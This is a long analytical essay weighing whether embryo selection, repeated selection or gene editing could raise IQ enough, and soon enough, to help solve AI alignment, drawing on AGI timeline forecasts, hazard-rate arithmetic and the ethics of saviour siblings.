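Herasight entered the market in 2025 with a score that it said was worth 6 to 9 IQ points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. It also accused its rival Nucleus of making misleading and unreliable predictions. Herasight's main evidence is that its score predicted nearly as well within families as between them, with effects of about 0.36 and 0.40, where 1 is perfect prediction. By the formula, these results imply a gain of 4 to 5 points with five embryos, 6 to 7 with ten, and 9 with about 30. By May 2026 the company was screening embryos for IQ, height and longevity, though Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, found experts wary.

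Nucleus made the more striking claim on 18 September 2026, when its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced a set of scores named Vitruvian and said that the company's intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". In November, Freedom Bunker repeated the number in a headline about a "14-Point IQ Boost". Nucleus's technical report gives the figure as 14.3 points, but this is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) made the same point to Italian readers.

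A couple who skipped the test would in effect pick an embryo at random, so the right comparison is with the average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one. This halves the figure. Nucleus's own report puts the gain at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

Those figures match the formula when R² is 0.19, so Nucleus's arithmetic is sound if the 19% is right. The company trained the score on data from about 500,000 people and tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a research collection of British volunteers' genetic and health data. The siblings had taken a test of verbal and numerical reasoning. A person's results on such a test vary from day to day, which hides part of the link between genes and underlying ability, so Nucleus adjusted its result upwards to estimate the full link.

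The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability rather than performance on one day. But the geneticist at The Infinitesimal had earlier used a large study of siblings to estimate that even a perfect score of this kind would predict only 14% of the variation within families, for a maximum gain of about 6 points with ten embryos. The adjustment probably explains part of the disagreement. Herasight's version seems to have raised the share predicted from about 16% to 20%, and the same step would raise the 14% maximum to about 18%. Nucleus's score would then be nearly perfect, yet Nucleus says the score captures only about 62% of the influence of common variants. Either the sibling study underestimated that influence or Nucleus has overestimated how much its score predicts.

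Independent researchers could settle the matter by testing the score on siblings whose data Nucleus did not use, but none appear to have done so by November 2026. The closest thing to an outside review is a ruling by the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, a week before Vitruvian launched. It recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest, because the company's evidence had not established this. Nucleus said it would appeal. The ruling concerned earlier advertising, so it does not show that the 19% is wrong.

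Even the IQ gains that the companies claim are modest by the standards of the emergency argument. For comparison, a person's scores on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average, according to The Infinitesimal.

### More embryos and repeated selection

In vitro gametogenesis would remove the limit on the number of embryos, because doctors would no longer depend on the dozen or so eggs they can collect from a woman's ovaries. Researchers have made eggs from mouse stem cells. The company Conception, backed by Sam Altman, is trying to make human eggs from blood cells, but City News Service's *Super babies?* describes such work as being at the frontier of research.

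More embryos alone would not be enough. Depending on which of the two better scores in the table they used, a couple could expect a gain of 8 to 12 points with 100 embryos and 11 to 15 with 1,000. They would also have to pay to test every embryo.

Laboratory-made eggs and sperm would also make repeated selection possible. A laboratory would take the best embryo from each of several unrelated couples, grow stem cells from it, and turn those cells into eggs or sperm. It would then combine these to make new embryos and select again. Each batch would start from the average of the embryos selected in the previous round, so the gains would add up. With ten embryos per batch and a score that predicts 10% of the variation, six rounds would give about 31 points and ten rounds about 52. A round might take months, whereas selection through ordinary births would take a human generation per round.

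These totals are upper limits. Every round reshuffles the DNA, which gradually separates the markers from the variants they stand for, and selection uses up the variation it depends on. The laboratory would also need to start with enough unrelated couples to avoid inbreeding. The first children would have genomes unlike those of anyone in the studies behind the score, and their immediate genetic parents would be embryos that were never born, so nobody could have observed how the selected combinations worked in an adult. Repeated selection has not been tried in humans because it requires the step Conception is still working on.

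### Editing many variants at once

Editing could in theory produce a gain of the same size in one generation. If a variant changes IQ by about 0.2 points, as Denecke and Korpan estimated, a gain of 30 points would take 150 successful edits and a gain of 50 would take 250. But a polygenic score contains many markers, and editing a marker has no effect unless it affects the brain itself. Selection works with markers because the embryo also inherits the variants that do. Editors would have to identify those variants or make many more edits to allow for wrong guesses.

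Editing even one gene in an embryo is still unreliable. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* describes a study in *Nature* of base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA instead of cutting through the strand. The researchers put the editor into one-cell human embryos shortly after fertilization. They targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, to test accuracy rather than to treat anyone. With a suitable delivery method, they changed every target copy of the gene, and the embryos continued to develop for several days. But some embryos had unintended changes near the target or elsewhere in the genome, some had cells that differed from one another (mosaicism), and a few had damaged chromosomes.

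Small failure rates compound over many edits. If each edit had a 99% chance of succeeding cleanly, independently of the others, the chance that all 150 would be clean is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. At 95% it would be about 1 in 2,200. A laboratory could avoid this by editing stem cells, reading their DNA, and continuing only with cells that had only the intended changes. It would then have to turn those cells into eggs or sperm, so editing at this scale seems to depend on in vitro gametogenesis.

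The companies trying to bring embryo editing to patients are far from making 150 edits. Origin Genomics, which the entrepreneur Cathy Tie started in March 2026, tests its gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie showed reporters an editor entering cells at the company's New York laboratory and called it "the very first step". According to NPR, Preventive, in San Francisco, is doing similar work. Both companies aim at disease, and Tie has ruled out using the technology to increase intelligence.

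Neither company could legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, one of dozens of countries that forbid it. The US ban does not prohibit the laboratory research that Origin does on donated embryos. Embryo selection is legal in the United States, and an opinion article in Live Science (2026) called the lack of regulation troubling. Repeated selection does not directly change DNA, so a ban on editing might not cover it.

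Stanford law professor Hank Greely warns that some people have died in first human trials of treatments that had shown no sign of danger beforehand, according to TecnoAndroid. Parents at risk of passing on a severe disease might accept such a danger if they had no other way to have a healthy child, but parents seeking a higher IQ would be endangering a child who would otherwise probably be healthy.

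### What a few points would be worth

A small rise in average IQ has a larger effect at the extremes. If a group's average rose by 5 points and its spread stayed the same, the share above 145 would rise from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 260. An advocate could therefore argue that even the embryo selection sold today would produce more of the people who might solve alignment.

A gain of 5 points would produce too few exceptionally intelligent people to help much. Among 10,000 children of typical parents, it would raise the expected number with IQs above 145 from about 14 to about 38. Those 24 additional people would join the million or more who already have such scores, almost none of whom work on the danger from AI. A gain of 30 points would put about 1,600 of the 10,000 above 145, and a gain of 50 points would put about 6,300 there. Only gains of that size would produce people much more intelligent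 than any existing researcher, which Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen hope for.

A gain of a few points can still support the supplementary claim, since parents may value it for their own child. It gives almost no support to the overriding claim, because it would hardly change the danger that is supposed to outweigh the objections. Advocates could reply that today's customers pay for the better scores that repeated selection would need. But repeated selection cannot begin until human eggs can be made from blood cells, and better scores would not solve that problem.

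## Whether a cohort born in the 2030s would arrive in time

Even if laboratory-made eggs made strong enhancement possible, the children would still have to grow up. The enhanced cohort is the people born with genetically raised expected intelligence, once they are old enough to work. They can help make AI safe only if nobody has built AGI before then.

### The timetable

Benson-Tilsen guessed in an online discussion that researchers with $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly have strong methods working within 5 to 10 years. Counting from 2026, the first children would be born between about 2031 and 2036. If they start serious research at 20 to 25, that work would begin between about 2051 and 2061.

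Those 5 to 10 years start when somebody provides the money, which nobody appears to have done. Preventive's $30 million is less than a sixth of the lower figure.

Some things could shorten the wait. Benson-Tilsen prefers to allow 15 to 20 years for growing up, since von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. A prodigy born in 2031 might therefore start contributing as early as 2046. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the If Anyone Builds It website that AI built for biotechnology might speed up the biological research. Yudkowsky said in an interview that if he could set the terms of a halt, he would exempt AI that works only on biology and has not learned from text on the internet.

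Other factors could lengthen the wait. Benson-Tilsen expects few parents to use the methods at first and regulators to obstruct them. One commenter thought that a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood before anyone dared to modify another more heavily, and put the whole wait at around 50 years, but called this a wild guess. Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers can skip that step because billions of living people already show what the common variants do, though none of them carries the combinations that a 50-point gain would need.

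Enhanced people would also need time to finish the research once they started it. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) assumes that they have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after the methods exist. They then work through ten stages of research, one after another, each taking two years on average. The solution therefore comes about 40 years after the methods, or in about 2071 if the methods are ready in 2031. An early supporter, who called genetic enhancement a life plan for solving alignment, similarly allowed ten years for development and thirty for growing up and spreading ideas. The supporter concluded that the plan would work only if AGI did not arrive before 2062, which "assumes pretty slow progress".

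### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts put AGI well before 2051. In July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032 among about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions. For a weaker kind of general AI, the median was August 2028. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety were asked when AGI would become as likely as not. Their median answer was 2033, and 73% gave at least even odds by 2035. People choose to work on AI safety partly because they expect AGI soon, so their agreement is less informative than it looks. But if they are right, the oldest children in the enhanced cohort will be toddlers when AGI arrives.

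AI companies give even earlier dates, though usually for something narrower than AGI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder (May 2026). OpenAI's date is a target, not a forecast, and companies that are raising money have reasons to sound confident.

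Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from a 16-hour task to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, or just under three years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, or whether a system that could do a year's work on well-defined tasks would count as AGI.

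The longest timeline comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and of people with a strong record of prediction. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's middle date was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

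A few well-informed people also expect AGI to take longer. Toby Ord, who helped devise the reversal test, told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that it could easily be more than a decade away. Even if it arrived in 2040, people born in the 2030s would still be too young to help.

Critics of enhancement rely heavily on these dates. One told Benson-Tilsen that if AGI comes within 15 years, enhanced humans will arrive too late to help. This critic wanted people to align AI first and then use it to develop enhancement faster and more safely. Another wrote that enhancement was "very clearly" slower than superintelligence, but softened this to "quite likely" after Benson-Tilsen objected. Yudkowsky, too, said in an interview that he did not expect there to be time for genetically engineered people, "but maybe".

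### Benson-Tilsen's own forecast

Benson-Tilsen expects AGI later than most people who worry about it. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he gave a 3 to 10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years, another 40 to 45% over the following 45 years, and a median of about 2075. He did not claim that these numbers were precise.

He told Mother Jones there was a 20 percent chance of AGI turning against humanity by 2050. If the 40 to 45% is spread evenly over its 45 years, his 2023 numbers give a 14 to 27% chance of AGI arriving by 2050, with a middle value of about 20%. The magazine's figure therefore seems to be his estimate for AGI arriving at all, not a separate estimate of how likely it is to turn hostile. He would see little difference, because he also wrote in 2023 that if AGI comes, everyone dies, but the difference matters to a reader who thinks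 AGI might turn out well.

His forecast is long because he thinks building a mind takes a number of deep ideas about intelligence, and that people have found few of them. Much of that work has to happen in sequence, so hiring more researchers speeds it up only a little. He thinks language models look more capable than they are because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. When a person talks fluently about a branch of mathematics, we can infer that they could recognize the same structure somewhere new and adapt the idea, but he argues that we can't infer this about a language model. He also objects to the claim that no obstacles to AGI remain, comparing it to assuming that a bridge will stay up because nobody can see a reason for it to fall.

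Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50%, argued for short timelines in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. He first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that systems trained on human writing might well stop there, and Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as first stated.

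Demski then argued that the companies had already changed their methods twice to get past such limits. In 2022 they began training models on people's judgements of which answers were better, and in 2024 on long chains of reasoning about problems whose answers a computer can check. Demski added that further changes could deal with the remaining weaknesses, that capabilities researchers can try again after every failure, and that an AI need not match people at everything if it is good enough at AI research to fix its own gaps.

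Demski admitted that his forecast depended on whom he had been talking to. His median was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo. This shift reflects how weak the evidence for any particular date is.

Some of the evidence for long AI timelines now looks weaker. Demski had complained that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a hidden, basic logical error. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, though it warned that the others could contain errors. Benson-Tilsen had said he would think the end much nearer if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as quickly. Proving hundreds of theorems may not be equivalent to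 inventing the concept of curvature, but it is closer than he seems to have expected.

His case for enhancement doesn't depend on a median of 2075, however. It requires only that nobody should be very confident in a short forecast, such as a chance above 80% within 15 years. Even a forecast of exactly 80% leaves a 20% chance of a longer timeline, in which an enhanced cohort might matter.

He adds that funders who share a short forecast make a collective mistake. Each pays for the few projects that seem most urgent, so a project that would help in thirty years gets nothing, even if everyone thinks it has some value. He asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the 3rd working to speed up enhancement. This is a sensible argument for spending some money on a neglected idea, but it does not show that the idea is important enough to override an objection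 to it.

### What an earlier start is worth

The annual hazard of AGI is the probability that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard is the same every year, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ,

where h is the hazard. With a hazard of 5%, the chance that AGI has not arrived after 29 years, in 2055, is 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. With a hazard of 10% it is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%.

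Assuming a constant hazard is a simplification, but it makes the forecasts comparable. The Metaculus median, about six years away, implies a hazard of about 11% a year. The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implies about 2%, and Benson-Tilsen's estimate of 20% by 2050 implies about 1%.

| Annual hazard | Forecast it roughly matches | No AGI by 2051 | No AGI by 2061 | No AGI by 2071 |
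|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Benson-Tilsen | 78% | 70% | 64% |
| 2% | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 60% | 49% | 40% |
| 5% | Benson-Tilsen's example of an aggressive forecast | 28% | 17% | 10% |
| 10% | Metaculus | 7% | 3% | 1% |

Benson-Tilsen does not claim that enhancement would probably arrive in time. He claims that bringing it forward is valuable even if it probably won't. If a plan saves the world in year 40 instead of year 50, it helps in exactly those futures where AGI would have come between the two dates. With a hazard of 5%, the chance of that is

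0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 = 0.052,

or about 5 percentage points. With a hazard of 10% it is 0.0148 − 0.0052, or about 1 point. His arithmetic is right. By the same formula, an earlier rescue is worth most, about 8 points, when the hazard is a little over 2% a year. If the hazard is much lower, AGI is unlikely to come during those ten years, and if it is much higher, AGI will probably have come already. So the plan should appeal most to people whose forecasts resemble those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and least to people who think AGI is a few years away.

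The 2022 essay has a fuller version, because nobody knows how long the enhanced researchers would take. Let s₁ and s₂ be the earlier and later dates on which the methods might be ready. For each possible length of the plan, t, he multiplies the chance that the plan takes that long by the chance that AGI arrives between t + s₁ and t + s₂, and adds up the results:

benefit = ∫ P(plan takes t years) × P(AGI arrives between t + s₁ and t + s₂) dt.

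With a hazard of 5% and his ten stages of research, having the methods ready in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by a little over 2.3 points. Because the hazard is constant, this gain is the chance that AGI arrives in years 5 to 10 (about 17.5%) multiplied by the chance that AGI does not arrive during the 40 or so years the plan needs once the methods are ready (about 13.5%). Having them ready in 10 years instead of 20 lowers the risk by 3.2 points. If the hazard is 10%, the gain from having them in 5 years instead of 10 falls to about 0.4 points.

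All these figures depend on assumptions, most of which Benson-Tilsen states himself.

The yearly chance of AGI is unlikely to stay constant. In his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that this chance is unusually high at present because companies are increasing their computing power faster than they can sustain. If the chance were 15% a year for ten years and then fell to 2%, moving the rescue from year 50 to year 40 would avert about 2 percentage points of risk, twice the gain under a constant 10%. However, AGI in the next ten years would also be more likely. A yearly chance that falls over time therefore strengthens Benson-Tilsen's case. One that rises as researchers accumulate ideas and AI does more of the research would weaken it, unless the rise came late.

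He also assumes that AGI will lead to catastrophe unless the plan succeeds. The AI safety leaders who answered the February survey gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. If a quarter of AGI arrivals ended in catastrophe, the 5 points would shrink to about 1.3.

He also assumes that the cohort succeeds, and says the results should be lowered to allow for failure. The early supporter with the life plan gave the scheme a 20 to 30% chance of making a major difference. If the cohort had a one-in-five chance of solving the problem, the 1.3 points would fall to about 0.26. That is still equivalent to about 20 million lives, but it is a twentieth of the figure we started with, and both fractions used to reduce it are guesses.

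The plan's most favorable assumption is that working on enhancement does not affect when AGI arrives, although Benson-Tilsen has warned that it might make AI companies hurry. If the work brought the enhanced cohort's help forward from year 50 to year 40 but also raised the annual chance of AGI arriving from 5% to 6.2%, the whole benefit would disappear. An increase that small would be impossible to detect.

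### Enhancing adults instead

Denecke and Korpan's plan to enhance living adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen agrees with the logic and says he would probably drop reprogenetics to join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to enhance adults. Without such an effort, he doubts that enhancing adults would be faster than reprogenetics.

He expects experiments to be slow. A researcher who tried a new treatment on a volunteer's brain might wait a year to see the effect and then have results from one person. The volunteer might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking, and would also get better at the tests by practising. Animals can show whether a treatment is dangerous but not whether it makes a person better at mathematics. Developing each new treatment could also take years. With brain implants, for example, he thinks each tenfold increase in the number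 of electrodes might take several years, and strong enhancement might need several such increases.

An adult brain is also harder to change. It has already pruned many of its connections and stiffened others, and it no longer has the processes that correct small disturbances during development. Finally, he sees no large market for enhancing adults. Millions of people use IVF, and many parents would pay to protect their children from disease with nearly the same techniques that could raise intelligence, but few people want an operation on a healthy brain. He concludes that enhancing adults would take a long series of expensive experiments, probably lasting decades, though he says he could easily be wrong.

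His reasons give more support to the view that adult enhancement may never work than to the view that it would be slower. An adult method does not have to wait 20 years for children to grow up, so research on it could take until the 2040s and still beat the cohort. Suppose that an adult method would be ready in 2041 if it worked at all. With a hazard of 5%, there is a 46% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2041, compared with 23% by 2055, so the adult method would be worth as much as the cohort even if it were only half as likely to succeed. With a hazard of 10%, it could be less than a quarter as likely to succeed and still be worth as much.

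Adults can also consent, so anyone who thinks the danger is close enough to override ordinary ethics has a strong reason to prefer research on adults. Benson-Tilsen can still reply that nobody knows how to begin enhancing adults, while the genetic route has a known sequence of steps. That is a good reason to think the genetic route is more likely to work eventually, but anyone who relies on this reply gives up the claim that the genetic route answers an urgent danger.

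### Too late, or no longer urgent

Timing is a problem for the emergency argument whether or not AI development is halted. If AI companies keep racing at the pace Metaculus forecasters expect, the danger is urgent, but there is only a 3 to 7% chance that AGI will not have arrived when the cohort starts work, so enhancement almost certainly comes too late. If governments halt AI for several decades, the cohort can arrive in time, but the danger is no longer urgent and the ordinary objections to enhancement regain much of their force.

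Advocates reply that a halt would be unstable. Benson-Tilsen compares it to bailing out a leaking boat, which is pointless unless someone also patches the hull. Theoretical research would continue, governments would change, and AGI might arrive anyway in any given year. Another advocate wrote that it would be a shame to win a pause and have "no game plan for what to do with that time". On this view, the danger remains grave throughout the halt, and the work has to start when the halt does, because children take 20 years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen also argues that, if alignment is too hard for present researchers but not for enhanced ones, having the enhanced researchers a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year.

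The reply is partly right. If a halt reduced the hazard to 1% a year, AGI would still have about a 30% chance of arriving by 2061, which is a serious risk. But governments would face a different choice, because they could spend five years on safety studies, public argument and better polygenic scores before the first birth. In Benson-Tilsen's model with a hazard of 1%, having the methods ready in 10 years instead of 5 adds about 3 percentage points of risk, or about 0.6 if the cohort has a one-in-five chance of success. A government might reasonably choose either the faster programme or the more careful one, which would meet some of the ordinary objections without giving up the plan.

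The reply is strongest if a halt lasts a long time and then fails. Suppose a perfect halt begins in 2026 and the hazard afterwards returns to 10% a year. The chance that AGI has not arrived by 2055 is then about 14% after a ten-year halt and about 39% after a twenty-year halt. In the twenty-year case, enhanced people might make a difference, and a government that had waited for the halt to weaken before starting would have started too late. Because nobody can know in advance how long a halt will last, this is an argument for preparing. Preparation includes research that harms no child, such as work on laboratory-made eggs in animals.

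During a halt of that length, people would also go without any medicines that AI might have produced, and many people alive now would die before it ended. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist will want a shorter halt than someone who cares mainly about future generations, and a shorter halt leaves less time for an enhanced cohort to grow up.

Leaders of AI companies have discussed slowdowns much more modest than the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman agreed that the companies need to pace the frontier. These measures would give today's researchers and governments more time and do not depend on anyone being more intelligent.

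Suppose a slowdown delayed AGI by two years. The chance that it has not arrived by 2055 would rise from 4.7% to 5.8% with an annual hazard of 10%, and from 23% to 25% with an annual hazard of 5%. Two more years might matter a great deal to people testing AI systems now, but a child conceived on the first day of the slowdown would be about fifteen months old when it ended.

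## Children conceived to save someone else

If an enhanced cohort grew up before anyone built AGI, some of its members would learn that their parents, or the people who paid for the research, had wanted them partly so that they could rescue everyone else. In the early 2000s, doctors, judges and philosophers debated the instrumentalization objection, which is that a child is being treated merely as a means, when parents began selecting embryos that could become "saviour siblings", children able to donate tissue to a sick brother or sister.

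### The Nash, Hashmi and Whitaker families

Molly Nash, an American girl, had Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that stops the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. The only known cure was a transplant of blood-forming cells from a donor with matching tissue. Tissue type depends mostly on a cluster of immune-system genes called HLA. Children inherit one version of the cluster from each parent, so two siblings have a one-in-four chance of matching. Molly's parents, Lisa and Jack, used IVF, and their doctors looked for an embryo that was free of the disease and matched her. Their son Adam was born in August 2000, and in October doctors gave Molly blood from his umbilical cord. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity, newspapers described him as "created", "designed" or even "bred" to save her.

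Raj and Shahana Hashmi, of Leeds, had a son, Zain, with beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that made him dependent on transfusions. Two months after the diagnosis they conceived another child naturally, hoping for a match for Zain. The baby, Haris, was healthy but did not match. They had needed no permission to conceive naturally, but their clinic had to apply to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility treatment in Britain, before they could use IVF with tissue typing.

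The HFEA agreed in December 2001, on conditions that *Selecting Saviour Siblings* (Sheldon and Wilkinson, 2004) lists in full. The sick child's condition had to be severe or life-threatening, and the embryos themselves had to be at risk of it. The family had to have explored every other treatment and source of tissue. The recipient could not be a parent, doctors could take only cord blood, and embryos could not be genetically modified to produce a match. Because a quarter of the Hashmis' embryos would have the disease and a quarter would match Zain, only about 3 in 16 would be usable. None of their first 14 embryos matched.

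Michelle and Jayson Whitaker made almost the same request for their son Charlie, who had Diamond Blackfan anaemia, another failure to make red blood cells. A transplant from a matching sibling would have given him a 90% chance of recovery. But his illness had arisen by chance, so a new baby was no more likely than any other to have it. The HFEA refused in 2002 because the test would benefit only Charlie. The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago, and their son Jamie, a perfect match, was born in June 2003. The HFEA revised its policy in July 2004 (Ram 2006, *Britain's new preimplantation tissue typing policy*). It now accepted that there was no good reason to distinguish between the two families, according to Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA allow PGD for HLA tissue typing*.

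Meanwhile, Josephine Quintavalle, whose campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics opposes the destruction of embryos, challenged the Hashmis' licence in court. The law allowed clinics to test whether an embryo was "suitable" for the woman. According to The Independent's *Lords lifts final legal barrier to 'saviour siblings'*, Quintavalle argued that "suitable" could only mean healthy, and that a wider meaning would let parents test for sex, hair colour and intelligence. She won in the High Court and lost in the Court of Appeal. In April 2005 five judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled unanimously that the HFEA had the power to license the test. By then, according to The BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"*, Zain was six and his parents had tried IVF six times without success.

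Progress Educational Trust's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* explains that the judges ruled only on who was entitled to decide whether saviour siblings were ethical. Parliament later wrote tissue typing into the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, which lets clinics look for a match when a sibling with a serious condition needs cord blood, bone marrow or other tissue, but not a whole organ.

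Quintavalle's prediction about intelligence has not come true in Britain, where the regulator treats choosing embryos by polygenic score as unlawful, according to *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*. In the United States, which has no comparable regulator, parents can choose embryos both for tissue type and for predicted IQ. This contrast supports Sheldon and Wilkinson's reply to the slippery slope argument, that a regulator can permit selection for one purpose and forbid it for another.

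### What the children had to do

The HFEA allowed doctors to collect a saviour sibling's cord blood, which they do after the birth with no extra procedure for the baby. If the cord blood is not enough, the same child is the obvious bone marrow donor. Doctors take marrow from the hip with a needle, usually under general anaesthetic. The HFEA said it had no authority over donations after birth. Sheldon and Wilkinson have little doubt that British courts would allow a healthy child to give bone marrow to a dying sibling, since judges have accepted that the donor benefits from the sibling's survival.

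Other writers are less comfortable with this. *Born to donate*, a paper on how Latin American countries should regulate the practice, argues that a procedure with no direct benefit to a child who cannot consent is much harder to justify than treatment. According to an article on adapting *The policy statement of the American academy of pediatrics* for Britain, the Academy accepts such donations only under certain conditions, including that no equally suitable adult relative will donate, that the donor and recipient have a strong and happy relationship, and that the donor agrees if old enough.

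There is little evidence about how the children fared. The HFEA wanted families to join follow-up studies, and its chair, Suzi Leather, said nobody knew what the social and emotional consequences would be. The oldest saviour siblings are now in their mid-twenties, but no systematic study of them as adults appears to exist. Both sides of the debate have therefore argued mostly from principle.

### Why "merely" matters

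Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we should treat humanity, in ourselves and in every other person, never merely as a means but always also as an end. People often leave out "merely" when they quote the rule, which makes it forbid even ordinary dealings with other people. A patient who receives a blood transfusion uses the donor as a means, and a passenger uses the bus driver. Neither does anything wrong, because the donor and the driver agreed for their own reasons and can stop. Treating someone as an end as well means letting their interests and choices limit what you may do to them.

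In *Ethics of using preimplantation genetic diagnosis to select a stem cell donor*, Boyle and Savulescu (2001) defended saviour siblings on the grounds that parents who plan to love and raise the child are not treating him merely as a donor, as they would be if they collected the cord blood and then gave him away.

Sheldon and Wilkinson point out that people have children to give an older child a playmate, to save a marriage or to have an heir, and that nobody asks fertile couples to justify themselves. Michelle Whitaker had always wanted four children, and said that "we just combined having more with helping Charlie". Sheldon and Wilkinson conclude that, since a ban would lead to the avoidable deaths of children like Charlie, objectors must explain why saving a life is a worse reason to have a child than the usual ones.

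Their comparison shows that having a further purpose does not by itself make conception wrong. It does not show that every common purpose is acceptable, since many people think that saving a marriage is a bad reason to have a baby. A purpose should be judged by how it affects the child. In 2003 the chairman of the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology suggested two tests. The parents must intend to love and care for the new child as much as the sick one, and doctors must not plan anything that would be unacceptable for a donor child who already existed.

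The campaign group Human Genetics Alert rejected this defence in *Why it is wrong to select embryos to be tissue donors*, arguing that selecting a donor turns the child into a tool, however good the purpose. This argument does not rely on embryos having a right to life. The strongest evidence for it is that the parents chose the embryo for its matching tissue type, which is useful only to somebody else. Parents who screen for beta thalassaemia also reject some embryos, but they do so because of what the disease would do to the person who had it.

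### Habermas and Feinberg

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised an objection to genetic design that applies even if the parents love the child. He argued that a teenager can challenge the way her parents raised her and gradually free herself from it, but she cannot do the same with a genetic decision they made before she was born. Habermas feared that someone who knew that another person had designed part of her nature would no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her designer's equal. Children outgrow their dependence on their parents, but a designed person can never trade places with her designer. He accepted genetic intervention against serious disease because he thought we can assume that the child would have agreed to it.

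Chance also gives everyone genes they did not choose, and nobody can argue with chance. The difference for Habermas is that the child knows someone intended her genes, and that knowledge should matter more the more the intention shaped her. A girl whose parents picked her from five embryos has genes that the same couple could have passed on by luck, and the choice probably gave her no more than about 5 IQ points. A girl with 150 deliberate edits has much more reason to see herself as somebody's design. Habermas's objection is therefore stronger against the gains that the emergency argument depends on than against the embryo selection on sale now.

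The American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) about rights that adults hold in trust for children. A six-year-old cannot choose a career or a religion, but her parents can violate her right to choose by closing off those options before she is old enough to consider them. Feinberg discussed Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school early, which would prepare them for farm life and little else.

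A higher IQ would usually open more careers than it closed, so Feinberg's argument gives little reason to object to selection for intelligence itself, but a strong reason to object to raising a child for a single career, whatever the child's genes. Critics reply that no parent can keep every future open, since a child who spends her afternoons on the violin can't spend them on football. A more defensible version of the right would require parents to leave a child a reasonable range of options and the ability to choose among them. Most childhoods meet that standard, but one spent training for alignment research might not.

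OpenGlobalRights' *Reproductive gene editing imperils universal human rights* warns that germline editing would deprive future generations of the choice to consent and threaten their right to decide their own futures. It considers embryo screening far less fraught, but consent cannot distinguish the two, because an embryo consents to neither.

### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why it is hard to say that a choice of embryo harms the child, a difficulty he called the non-identity problem. We normally say that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose parents choose embryo B over embryo A because B has the right tissue, and B later finds it painful to have been wanted for that reason. If they had chosen differently, B would never have existed. Unless B's life is not worth living,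 B cannot claim that the choice left B worse off.

Sheldon and Wilkinson used this argument against the HFEA's best reason for treating the two British families differently. To test an embryo, a laboratory removes one of its six to ten cells, and nobody could rule out long-term effects. The HFEA reasoned that the Hashmis' child would gain freedom from the disease in return for this risk, while the Whitakers' child would gain nothing. But the test only identifies an embryo that is already healthy. The child's only benefit is that doctors implant that embryo rather than another, and the Whitakers' child gains this as much as the Hashmis'. Sheldon and Wilkinson add that if every tested embryo had to benefit, clinics could not test embryos at all, because they discard many of them.

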